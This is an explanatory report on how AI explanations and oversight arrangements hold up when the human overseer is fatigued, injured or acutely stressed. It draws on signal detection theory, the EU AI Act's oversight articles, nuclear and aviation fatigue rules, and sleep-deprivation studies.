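# Designing AI explanations for overseers who are fatigued, injured or acutely stressed

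## What an overseer does and what an explanation is for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches an AI system and has the power to approve, correct or stop what it does. A doctor who signs off a machine's reading of a scan is an overseer. So is an engineer who grants or refuses an AI agent's request to change a live database (an agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own). Overseers rarely have time to redo the system's work, so they use its explanation instead. An explanation is anything the system shows them to support their judgement, such as reasons, evidence, a statement of uncertainty or a summary of the steps it took.

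Some of this work happens at night, in emergencies or at the end of long shifts, and overseers may be short of sleep, hurt or acutely stressed when asked for a decision. Researchers have long studied people in these conditions and have run many experiments on AI explanations, but they have seldom studied the two together. We must therefore infer most of what we can say about explanations for such overseers from related research, and doing so carefully requires a few borrowed concepts.

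### Three tasks

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but requiring a person to be present doesn't settle what that person should accomplish. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) noted in 2025 that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

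On this definition, an overseer can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a safety driver does by grabbing the wheel. *Error detection* means noticing that an output is bad and deciding whether to override it. This depends on whether the error is visible, whether this person can see it, and whether they have a remedy that works. In *synergy*, the person overrides the system where it is wrong and leaves it alone where it is right, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

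These tasks need different explanations. A driver taking the wheel needs to know where the car is and what the machine has just stopped doing, and has little use for knowing why it changed lanes ten minutes ago. Someone checking a scan needs to be able to find the evidence in it. For the overseer and the system to do better together than either would alone, the overseer also needs some sign of when the system is more likely to be right than they are.

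Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and then watching what changed. Monitoring only works if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. One of their examples is a tool that examines head scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Its explanation could fail at any of these three points: the tool might not display the probability, it might display it in small grey print, or the radiologist might read 70% as near certainty. Intervening also requires authority, skill, willingness and a feasible action. An explanation can't supply any of these, so an overseer can understand the system perfectly and still be responsible for it without being able to stop it.

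People also oversee AI systems at a slower pace, for instance by reviewing aggregate data for signs that a model has drifted. The overseer's functional state presumably matters less there, because a developer with a month of logs to read can usually rest before starting.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation succeeds if the overseer who sees it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it, and uses a definition under which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on the difference. An overseer who spots a wrong dose but approves it anyway meets only the first requirement.

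Feeling informed is something else. In the experiment behind *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants worked on a hard task in three stages. Alone, they got 37.0% right. Once they saw the AI's answer they got 49.8%, and once they also saw its explanation they got 48.8%. Confidence rose, though not by much, while the explanation added nothing to accuracy. (The participants had also heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so simply copying it would have served them better than what they did.)

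*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the correlation between how much people trusted the AI and how often they followed it was .425, so trust accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Low trust can be useful in an overseer. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". So if overseers report that the explanations are clear and the system is trustworthy, that is weak evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

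Behaviour can mislead too. An overseer who approves 95 correct outputs in a row may have checked each one, may have been able to reach the same answers unaided, or may simply have pressed the button 95 times. To separate these cases, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that the researchers could count who changed their mind and in which direction. The method is clean, but it is not much like approving an agent's requests, where the overseer usually sees the proposed action first and may never form an independent view. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 experiments. The review's table of interventions lists explanations based on similar examples, or on the features that drove the output, under "no effect" on appropriate reliance.

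### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, named these failures long before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review is a standard source for the older terms. In each example below, a radiologist oversees the head-scan tool.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Using automated advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself | The radiologist takes "no bleed" as settled and does not open the scan |
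| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants | The tool misses one bleed in twenty, and the radiologist checks one scan in five hundred |
| Commission error | Following automated advice that is wrong | The tool marks a harmless shadow as a bleed, and the radiologist orders treatment |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it | The tool marks nothing, and the radiologist overlooks a visible bleed |
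| Overreliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong | The radiologist signs a report that puts the bleed on the wrong side |
| Underreliance | Rejecting AI output that is right | After three false alarms, the radiologist dismisses a true one |

The terms overlap, but automation bias and complacency are ways of working, while overreliance and underreliance are results. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the first two as closely related, with attention central to both. Either kind of problem can occur without the other. A radiologist who never opens the scan shows automation bias even when the tool is right, and one who studies the scan carefully but is still misled by the tool has overrelied on it. The remedies differ, because a better explanation might help the careful radiologist but can't do much for someone who isn't reading.

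### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer may miss an error because they can't see it, or because they notice something odd and let it pass. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. Psychologists first used it to study perception, in experiments where a listener had to say whether a faint tone was present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, who have to detect an error in the AI's output instead of a tone, and who object instead of saying yes.

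The theory assumes that each output raises some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than right ones, but the amount varies within each group, so a graph shows two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At zero, the overseer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The *criterion*, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the overseer objects, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Zero is neutral, a negative value means the overseer objects readily, and a positive value means the overseer needs stronger suspicion to object.

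Both come from two observable rates. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops and F the share of right outputs that they stop. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods, which for two curves of equal spread come to:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is also possible to go the other way, from an assumed sensitivity and criterion to the number of errors caught.

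Here is an invented example. An agent sends 200 requests in a shift, of which 10 are wrong. A rested overseer has a sensitivity of 2 and a tired one has a sensitivity of 1. (These values are for illustration; they are not a measurement of what tiredness does.)

| Overseer | Sensitivity | Criterion | Wrong requests caught, of 10 | Right requests stopped, of 190 | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
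| Rested, neutral | 2 | 0 | about 8 | about 30 | 84% |
| Tired, neutral | 1 | 0 | about 7 | about 59 | 69% |
| Tired, quick to object | 1 | −0.5 | about 8 | about 95 | 52% |
| Tired, slow to object | 1 | +1 | about 3 | about 13 | 90% |

With a neutral criterion, the tired overseer catches nearly as many errors as the rested one. The main harm is that the tired overseer stops 59 correct requests, twice as many as before.

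The last two rows describe a person who is exactly as tired, and exactly as bad at telling right from wrong, as in the row above them. Only the readiness to object has changed. A supervisor who counts caught errors would find the quick objector as careful as the rested overseer, and might not notice that half of the legitimate work has stopped. The slow objector lets through seven wrong requests out of ten and looks careless. But a supervisor who counts correct decisions would rank that person above the rested overseer, at 90% against 84%. (Approving everything without looking would score 95%, because errors are rare.)

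None of these counts alone can show whether an overseer's judgement has deteriorated. The same difficulty arises in tests for jobs that involve AI, where scoring only the errors caught would give full marks to a candidate who objected to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection to model the checking tasks in these job tests.

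A neutral criterion isn't always best, either. When there are 19 right requests for every wrong one, it suits jobs where letting one wrong request through does as much harm as stopping 19 right ones. Where mistakes are easy to undo, a sensible overseer would object less readily.

The distinction also matters in practice, because remedies that work for a changed criterion would fail if sensitivity were falling. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes. The inspectors can still see the faults about as well as before. Applying this finding to people who oversee AI is an inference from factory work. Also, d′ measures sensitivity alone only if both curves are normal and equally wide. If some AI errors are obvious and others nearly invisible, the calculated sensitivity will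 change when the criterion does.

An explanation can raise overseers' sensitivity or merely make them readier to say yes, and the second effect can be mistaken for the first. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably depend on whether the advice was correct. This looks more like a small shift of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on the AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy.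 People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

People often reject AI advice, even when it is correct. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on topics from skin cancer to faked videos. When people's own answer disagreed with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was correct, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. If accepting correct advice counts as a hit, these pooled rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4, lower even than that of the tired overseer in the invented example, and show a marked reluctance to change one's mind. The comparison is rough because it covers only cases where the person and the AI had already disagreed, which are probably the harder ones. Across 16 conditions in which the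 AI explained its answers, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

None of these experiments set out to test tired, injured or acutely stressed readers. They do suggest that the starting point is low. If an explanation doesn't improve sensitivity in ordinary participants, there is little reason to assume it will in people who are worse off.

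### Functional state

*Functional state* is a person's present capacity to do a task, which sleep, stress, injury and workload can change. It is distinct from skill. A radiologist has the same training at 10 a.m. and at 4 a.m. the next day, but may have a different functional state. A change of state could alter sensitivity, criterion or both, and finding out which requires measuring H and F together.

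An *impaired overseer* is one whose functional state has dropped because of fatigue, injury or acute stress. Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, and people tend to confuse it with high workload and time pressure. An overseer with two hundred requests to get through has a high workload, and one with ten seconds for each request is under time pressure, but either may be calm. Someone who has just heard an explosion nearby may be acutely stressed even with only one request and all afternoon to answer it. The three impairments can also coincide, as they would if a collision threw a sleeping ship's officer against a bulkhead and the officer then had to decide whether to let the automatic steering continue.

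## Whether oversight rules assume an alert overseer

The complaint that oversight rules take an alert overseer for granted rests on four premises:

1. Oversight lowers risk only if the overseer can notice errors and act on them.
2. That ability varies with functional state.
3. Rules and tools specify what the system must show and what training the person needs, but not what state the person must be in.
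4. The need for oversight is often greatest when the overseer's state is poor.

An organisation could follow every rule and still have nobody fit to catch a serious error if three claims hold: exhaustion makes errors harder to catch, the rules ignore exhaustion, and exhaustion tends to coincide with danger. Few people would dispute the first. The second depends on how one reads a few words in the EU's AI Act, and there is little data on the third.

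### What an effective overseer needs

Oversight can stop some errors even when the overseer notices none, so the claim that it works only if the overseer notices errors is too strong if taken literally. An overseer who decided each of an agent's requests by coin toss would stop about half of the wrong ones, but also about half of the right ones, which would itself be dangerous if the requests were for insulin doses. Reducing risk without doing comparable harm requires an overseer who can tell good outputs from bad and intervene when they are bad.

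In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. *Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which they can't do if, for example, the stop button is broken. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

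Explanations contribute to epistemic access, but the overseer's functional state bears most directly on self-control. Sterz and colleagues list severe sleep deprivation, intoxication and seizures as ways to lose it. Boredom can also cause this, so they count oversight of a fleet of driverless cars as ineffective if the task is so dull that any normal person's mind would drift. Speed isn't a problem in itself, since someone who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker, still counts as self-controlled.

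Ordinary tiredness fits less neatly under self-control. A radiologist at the end of a night shift can usually still open a scan when they decide to. The more likely problem is that they miss a bleed on it, which is a failure of epistemic access. A table in the paper allows for this by marking exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but not to causal power. The difference matters for design because a clearer explanation might help a radiologist who is looking at the scan, but it can't help one who has fallen asleep.

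All of this work is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical research on which factors affect which condition. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) paraphrase self-control as not being "fatigued or drunk", which is a far stricter standard than not being severely sleep-deprived. Neither group tested at what point between these two standards an overseer stops being effective. The evidence that sleep loss, stress and injury impair people in general is much better, but most of it comes from tasks other than overseeing AI. It is therefore a fairly safe inference that functional state affects oversight, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

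The four conditions could also shift responsibility towards employers. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this view, an overseer too short of sleep to control their own actions is not responsible for the error they approve, although they might be responsible for having come to work. Whoever drew up the rota might then be responsible for the error.

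### The wording of the AI Act

The AI Act deals with oversight mainly in Article 14, which binds providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated on 27 July 2026, the first paragraph requires a design that people can oversee effectively for as long as the system is in use. The fourth paragraph adds the detail. Providers must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

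- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state (one in which it can wait without causing harm)

The article does not mention fatigue, injury or stress, and "enabled" describes what the system offers the overseer. A provider could therefore supply a legible display, a working override and a clear manual, and fairly claim to have met every item on the list, whatever the condition of the person on duty.

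The AI Act's only reference to the overseer's psychology is to automation bias, and it requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of it. Sterz and colleagues find the item out of place, since exhaustion and many other psychological factors also matter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no explanation in the legislative history of why the Act names this bias and no other. They list the overseer's tiredness among its causes, along with workload, training and interface design. A provider can improve the interface but can't control how well a hospital's night doctor has slept.

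Under the Act, the hospital is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A doctor who has been awake for 24 hours still holds the same certificates and position, and so still meets the first three requirements on paper. Only "support" could be read to include rest or relief, and the article doesn't define it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

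None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or asylum cases, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The delay gives European committees time to finish the technical standards on how to comply.

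### Standards and official guidance

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The committee first planned to cover it in prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, but the May draft of that document, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Germany's standards body published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October.

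The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Review of oversight assignments" and "Automation bias and human factors". The human factors heading has two entries, one on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it. No heading mentions fatigue, sleep or stress. This is only weak evidence of an omission, since a limit on shift length could come under "Overload and conflict".

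Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to Article 14 with much more practical detail. It asks providers for an interface that both technical and non-technical staff can use. Providers and deployers both need a governance model that includes procedures, risk management, and training followed by an assessment of what people learned. The guide also suggests a test mode that produces deliberate errors to check whether overseers catch them. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are a great many. The guide contains nothing on fatigue, sleep or stress, and none of the 32 items of documentation it lists for providers and deployers is a record of the overseer's hours or condition.

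The advice to validate every action could even make matters worse. In one of AESIA's examples, a doctor approves each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a doctor with 80 such patients, each on four doses a day, would have 320 doses to approve daily. Faas and colleagues tested a less demanding task of this kind, giving psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study did not deprive participants of sleep, and they could stop after 20 minutes, so a fatigued overseer on a long shift might find such checking harder.

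Other official guidance does address the overseer's condition. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the belief that human operators "are able to do the task". It asks organisations to provide "stable, healthy, and fair work conditions" and enough time for review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, adds that effectiveness depends partly on the circumstances in which oversight operates. But the TechDispatch does not aim to interpret the law, and advice about working conditions is not a requirement to check that the overseer on duty is fit.

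Tools have a similar gap, at least where software that routes difficult cases to a human reviewer takes the reviewer's capacity as constant.

### Does "effective" already cover it?

A lawyer might argue that the Act doesn't need to mention fatigue because its general requirements already cover it. Article 14 requires effective oversight throughout the period of use, and a person who can't stay awake can't oversee a system effectively. The oversight measures must also suit the system's "context of use", which on this reading includes a night shift in intensive care.

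This interpretation of the law is quite strong. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard and argue that a mere notice about automation bias should not satisfy it. They also find it plausible that deployers must make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. Workload is one cause that deployers control, so a court could well extend their duty to rosters and rest.

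A hospital can't use the word "effective" to decide who may be on duty tonight. The word works better as a test for a court after something has gone wrong, though even then it is hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad approval will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a bias usually takes many decisions. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on an overseer's decisions for signs of inattention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. A provider could test its interface on rested volunteers at 2 p.m. and honestly report good results, but a regulator would learn very little from them about how the same people would do at 4 a.m.

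The AI Act allows the overseer's state to be considered, and arguably makes it relevant, but does not expressly require anyone to check it. The premise that oversight rules assume an alert overseer therefore needs rewording.

Labour law is the other possible safeguard against unfit overseers. Article 26 leaves a deployer's duties under other laws intact, and the EU's Working Time Directive already entitles most employees to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and caps the average working week at 48 hours. These rules surely prevent some of the worst rosters, but the directive has many exceptions and limits only hours at work. A doctor who spent the whole rest period up with a sick child could be unfit to oversee an AI system while their hours comply with the directive, as could a ship's officer who hit their head an hour into the watch. Working-time law also doesn't cover what the AI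 system should do once its overseer is unfit.

### Rules that limit hours for safety's sake

The directive's main concern is the worker. In the nuclear industry, a tired worker is also a danger to everyone else, and the US rule for nuclear plants treats fatigue as a safety problem. Under eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, from the online edition of the US federal regulations, plants must schedule shifts with the aim of "preventing impairment from fatigue". The rule covers people in specified safety and security jobs and sets three caps:

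| Period | Most hours a person may work |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 |
| Any 48 hours | 26 |
| Any 7 days | 72 |

Workers must normally have a 10-hour break between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. A plant may exclude a break during a shift from a worker's total hours only if the worker had a reasonable chance to sleep and a suitable place to do so. Each year the plant must review its workers' hours and performance, including the cases of anyone it assessed for fatigue.

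Someone in the sixteenth hour of a shift is still within these limits, and the rule allows exceptions. Hours worked are also only a proxy for a person's state, since two people can finish the same roster in very different condition.

The US rules for passenger airline pilots, in Part 117 of the aviation regulations, come closer to regulating alertness itself. For a crew without relief pilots, the longest permitted duty period runs from 9 to 14 hours, depending on the number of flights and the hour at which duty starts. A pilot who starts at 1 a.m. gets 9 hours, because the limits allow for the body clock. Before reporting, pilots must have 10 hours of rest with a chance of 8 hours' uninterrupted sleep. Each pilot must then declare that they are fit for duty before the flight, and the airline may not let a pilot fly who reports being too tired to do so safely. Article 14 requires no such declaration.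 The declaration depends on tired pilots judging their own tiredness, but it does require them to make that judgment before each flight.

Neither rule mentions AI. The nuclear limits apply to the job, so they would presumably still cover a control-room operator who began to oversee an AI tool. They would not cover a hospital doctor or a software engineer who took on the same kind of oversight.

### Whether need and exhaustion coincide

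The claim that overseers perform worst when people need them most has the least evidence. Many of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk help mark exams, sort job applications or decide who gets a benefit. Much of this work happens in office hours, and a decision can often wait until the next day if the overseer has slept badly.

A system that runs around the clock will make some of its errors at night. If errors occur at a steady rate, a third of them will fall in an eight-hour night shift, which is enough to make the overseer's state matter. The night is then more dangerous than the day only if the overseer is worse at catching errors then.

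Need and exhaustion rise together only if they share a cause, such as a fire, an attack or a long outage that produces hard decisions and also keeps people awake, hurts them or frightens them. Under the nuclear rule, a plant need not give its security staff their usual minimum of days off, or hold them to the alternative limit of 54 hours a week on average, during the first 60 days of an increased threat. The three caps in the table still apply, so a guard can lawfully work up to 72 hours in a week. The regulators evidently expected guards to work longer when an attack seemed more likely, and decided to allow it.

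Nobody seems to have counted how many high-stakes AI approvals fall to people who are fatigued, injured or acutely stressed. Until someone does, the premise that overseers may be impaired is safest for work such as emergency medicine, plant security and military operations, where the event that calls for a decision can also impair the person making it.

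## How sleep loss changes judgement

Suppose four radiologists are on duty at 4 a.m. and all say they are tired. The first has been awake since 7 a.m. the day before. The second has spent six hours in bed every night for two weeks. The third slept soundly until 6 p.m. but is now working at the hour when the body is most inclined to sleep. The fourth was asleep until the phone rang two minutes ago. These conditions develop and wear off differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

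| Condition | Radiologist at 4 a.m. | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| One long period awake | Up for 21 hours | Performance holds for about 16 hours, then drops |
| Repeated short nights | Six hours in bed for 14 nights | Performance gets worse day by day |
| The body's nightly low point | Slept by day, awake for 10 hours | Alertness dips before dawn and then recovers |
| Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking | Awake for two minutes | Worst at once, mostly gone within the hour |

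In *Crew Schedules, Sleep Deprivation, and Aviation Performance*, Caldwell argues that the risks for pilots rise substantially if they have been awake for more than 16 hours, have slept less than six hours before duty, or are working when they would usually be asleep. More than one of these conditions can apply at once.

### Time awake and the body clock

The pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock also raises and lowers alertness over roughly 24 hours, whether or not the person has slept. On an ordinary day, sleep pressure climbs through the afternoon and evening, but the clock promotes wakefulness during those hours, so a rested person performs about as well at 8 p.m. as at 10 a.m. Late at night, the clock stops promoting wakefulness just as sleep pressure gets high.

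The body clock has a large effect on people who are short of sleep but little effect on people who are rested. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, rested participants' performance stayed largely stable through a 16-hour day. Participants who had stayed up for 21 hours, into the early morning, were sleepier, less vigilant and slower at processing information. The radiologist who slept until 6 p.m. is therefore probably less impaired at 4 a.m. than the one who has been up for 21 hours, even though their body clocks may be at the same point.

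The body clock can also improve people's performance without any sleep. Previc, Lopez and Ercoline had ten pilots fly a series of simulator flights while staying awake for 34 hours. Flying errors peaked after about 24 to 28 hours and then fell, even though the pilots still hadn't slept. The most likely reason is that their body clocks were making them more alert again. An overseer who struggled at dawn might seem recovered by mid-afternoon but still need a night's sleep.

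### Two weeks of short nights

Sleeping only six hours is more common than missing a whole night. In a laboratory experiment with 48 healthy adults, researchers allowed some participants four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance on every cognitive task worsened as the nights went on. By the end, their deficits were as large as those caused by up to two nights without sleep.

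In the study, lapses of alertness rose almost linearly with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours, roughly two hours over that threshold, which adds up to about 30 excess hours over two weeks. An organisation that checks only whether its overseers slept last night would miss this build-up.

### The comparison with alcohol

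Researchers often express sleep loss as an equivalent amount of alcohol. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reports that, on real roads, a night without sleep increased weaving (the standard deviation of a car's position in its lane) by 4.2 cm. A blood alcohol level of 0.8 mg/mL (0.08%), the legal limit for drivers in England and most of the US, has about the same effect. Many drives had to end early because the drivers were too tired, so the average may understate the effect of sleep loss.

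*The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* found that sleep loss slowed braking and lane changes in a driving simulator by 0.63 seconds compared with a rested drive, while alcohol slowed them by 0.12 seconds. The review *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* equates the loss of motor performance from sleep loss with that caused by a blood alcohol level of 0.05–0.1%.

These comparisons are good evidence that a sleepless person shouldn't drive home, but weaker evidence about how well that person can judge an explanation. Keeping a car in its lane is monotonous and needs unbroken attention, and sleep loss impairs tasks of that kind most reliably. Reading an explanation doesn't need unbroken attention, because a reader who loses focus for two seconds can reread the sentence.

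### Familiar rules and changed rules

Harrison and Horne's review, *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), reports that sleep-deprived people do badly at simple, dull tasks, but that short-term sleep loss doesn't impair performance on complex tasks that are logical and follow rules. The review's explanation is that people try harder when work is interesting, which makes up for the lost sleep. But they still do worse when they have to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, think of something new, ignore a competing distraction or communicate well.

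*Feedback Blunting* (2015), by Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University, describes an experiment on one of these weaknesses. The researchers kept 13 adults awake for 62 hours and let another 13 sleep. Participants saw numbers one at a time and had less than a second to respond or hold back. Responding to some numbers brought a pretend reward and responding to others brought a loss, and participants had to learn from the results which were which. The researchers then swapped the two sets without warning.

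The rested participants adapted within 8 to 16 numbers. After 40 numbers the sleep-deprived ones still had almost no success, according to a university news release, Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. Their skin also reacted less to wins and losses, which suggests that bad results affected them less. They had lapses of attention, but these couldn't explain the failure to adapt. Their performance on a separate test of scanning items held in memory did not drop significantly.

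A later experiment came close to testing whether sleep-deprived people can adapt to a change when someone tells them about it. *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2017) tested 34 adults who had been awake for 31.5 hours and 15 who had slept. Participants saw pairs of letters and clicked the left mouse button when A came before X, and the right button for any other pair. After 160 trials, the researchers told them that the left button was now for B followed by Y.

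| Pair shown after the change | Left clicks, no sleep | Left clicks, rested |
|---|---|---|
| B–Y (the new target, left click correct) | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| A–X (the old target, left click wrong) | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| A–Y (old first letter, left click wrong) | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| B–X (old second letter, left click wrong) | 23.1% | 19.7% |

The sleepless participants understood the announcement and mostly followed it, but they still clicked for the old pair about eight times as often as the rested group did. Whitney and colleagues conclude that people without sleep can take in a new rule but can't keep the old one from interfering.

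The group averages also suggest that people who had not slept were less able to tell the new targets from the old ones, not merely less likely to object. Putting those averages into the signal detection formulas gives a sensitivity of about 2.3 without sleep and 3.9 with it, while the criterion stays fairly close to neutral in both groups (0.1 and 0.3). This calculation is rough because it uses averages instead of each person's scores. If tired overseers lose the same ability, urging them to be more suspicious would mainly make them stop more correct requests.

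Sleep loss may impair judgement through more than drowsy inattention. Whitney and colleagues compared participants with different versions of a gene that affects dopamine receptors. One version seemed to protect people's ability to switch rules but not their vigilance, which suggests that sleep loss harms the two abilities in partly separate ways. The result needs repeating because the study had only 34 sleep-deprived participants, divided into three genetic groups.

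*A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 studies of 712 healthy people and supports the part of this pattern that concerns holding back a response. Sleep loss moderately impaired performance on tasks where people had to respond quickly to most signals but ignore some, and on tasks where they had to cancel a response at the last moment. A short sleep may not undo this harm. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but until they had a full night's sleep, they still responded when they should have held back. An overseer who has had only a short sleep could therefore react quickly again but still act when they should wait.

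Experienced professionals show some of the same unevenness. O'Hagan, Issartel and colleagues (2020), in *Flying on empty*, kept seven airline pilots awake for 24 hours and tested them every three hours over the last 12. After 20 hours awake, the pilots did significantly worse on nearly every test. The effect on flying itself is unclear, because the paper's abstract reports no significant impairment in flying performance but also lists it among the things that got worse. Dolan (2019), in *New research highlights why sleep loss poses an insidious threat*, reports that the pilots could still hold their flight path and calculate fuel accurately, but their other calculations got worse after 15 hours and they found it harder to answer questions about what was happening around the aircraft. That fits the idea that practised routines last longest. With only seven pilots, though, not finding a significant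 effect is weak evidence that there was none.

### The first minutes after waking

An overseer on call may have to judge an explanation just after waking. Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck tested emergency decisions in that state for the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997). They used a fire alarm to wake 12 young adults twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. Each participant then spent half an hour in bed playing a computer game in which they sent a truck and a helicopter to put out forest fires.

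Pisani and Bruck counted only the trees and houses that the player had saved, excluding the third or so that would have survived if the player had done nothing. In the first three minutes after waking from deep sleep, participants saved 51% as much as they did when fully awake, compared with 65% after waking from REM sleep. Performance after deep sleep then stayed at 68–75% of normal until the twelfth minute and reached 96% over the next three minutes.

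Later work suggests that 15 minutes is somewhat optimistic. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* found that recovery levelled off about 35 minutes after waking, and *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* cites studies in which some effects lasted two hours. Sleep inertia is worse if the person wakes from deep sleep, was already short of sleep, or wakes near the body's daily low point, which is about 3 to 5 a.m. for someone who usually sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

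A military exercise is closer to reading an explanation. Instructors woke ten junior officers without warning at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan, on paper, a response to an enemy attack. The written briefing mixed relevant, irrelevant and misleading information, and halfway through an update arrived that called for a change of tactics. Ten others did the same exercise after sleeping until 7:30. Eight of the officers woken at 3 a.m. failed, compared with three of the others. They were worse at picking out the relevant information and at using the cover and resources they had, but their logical and highly trained skills held up. The exercise combined short sleep, the nightly low point and sleep inertia, so their effects can't be separated.

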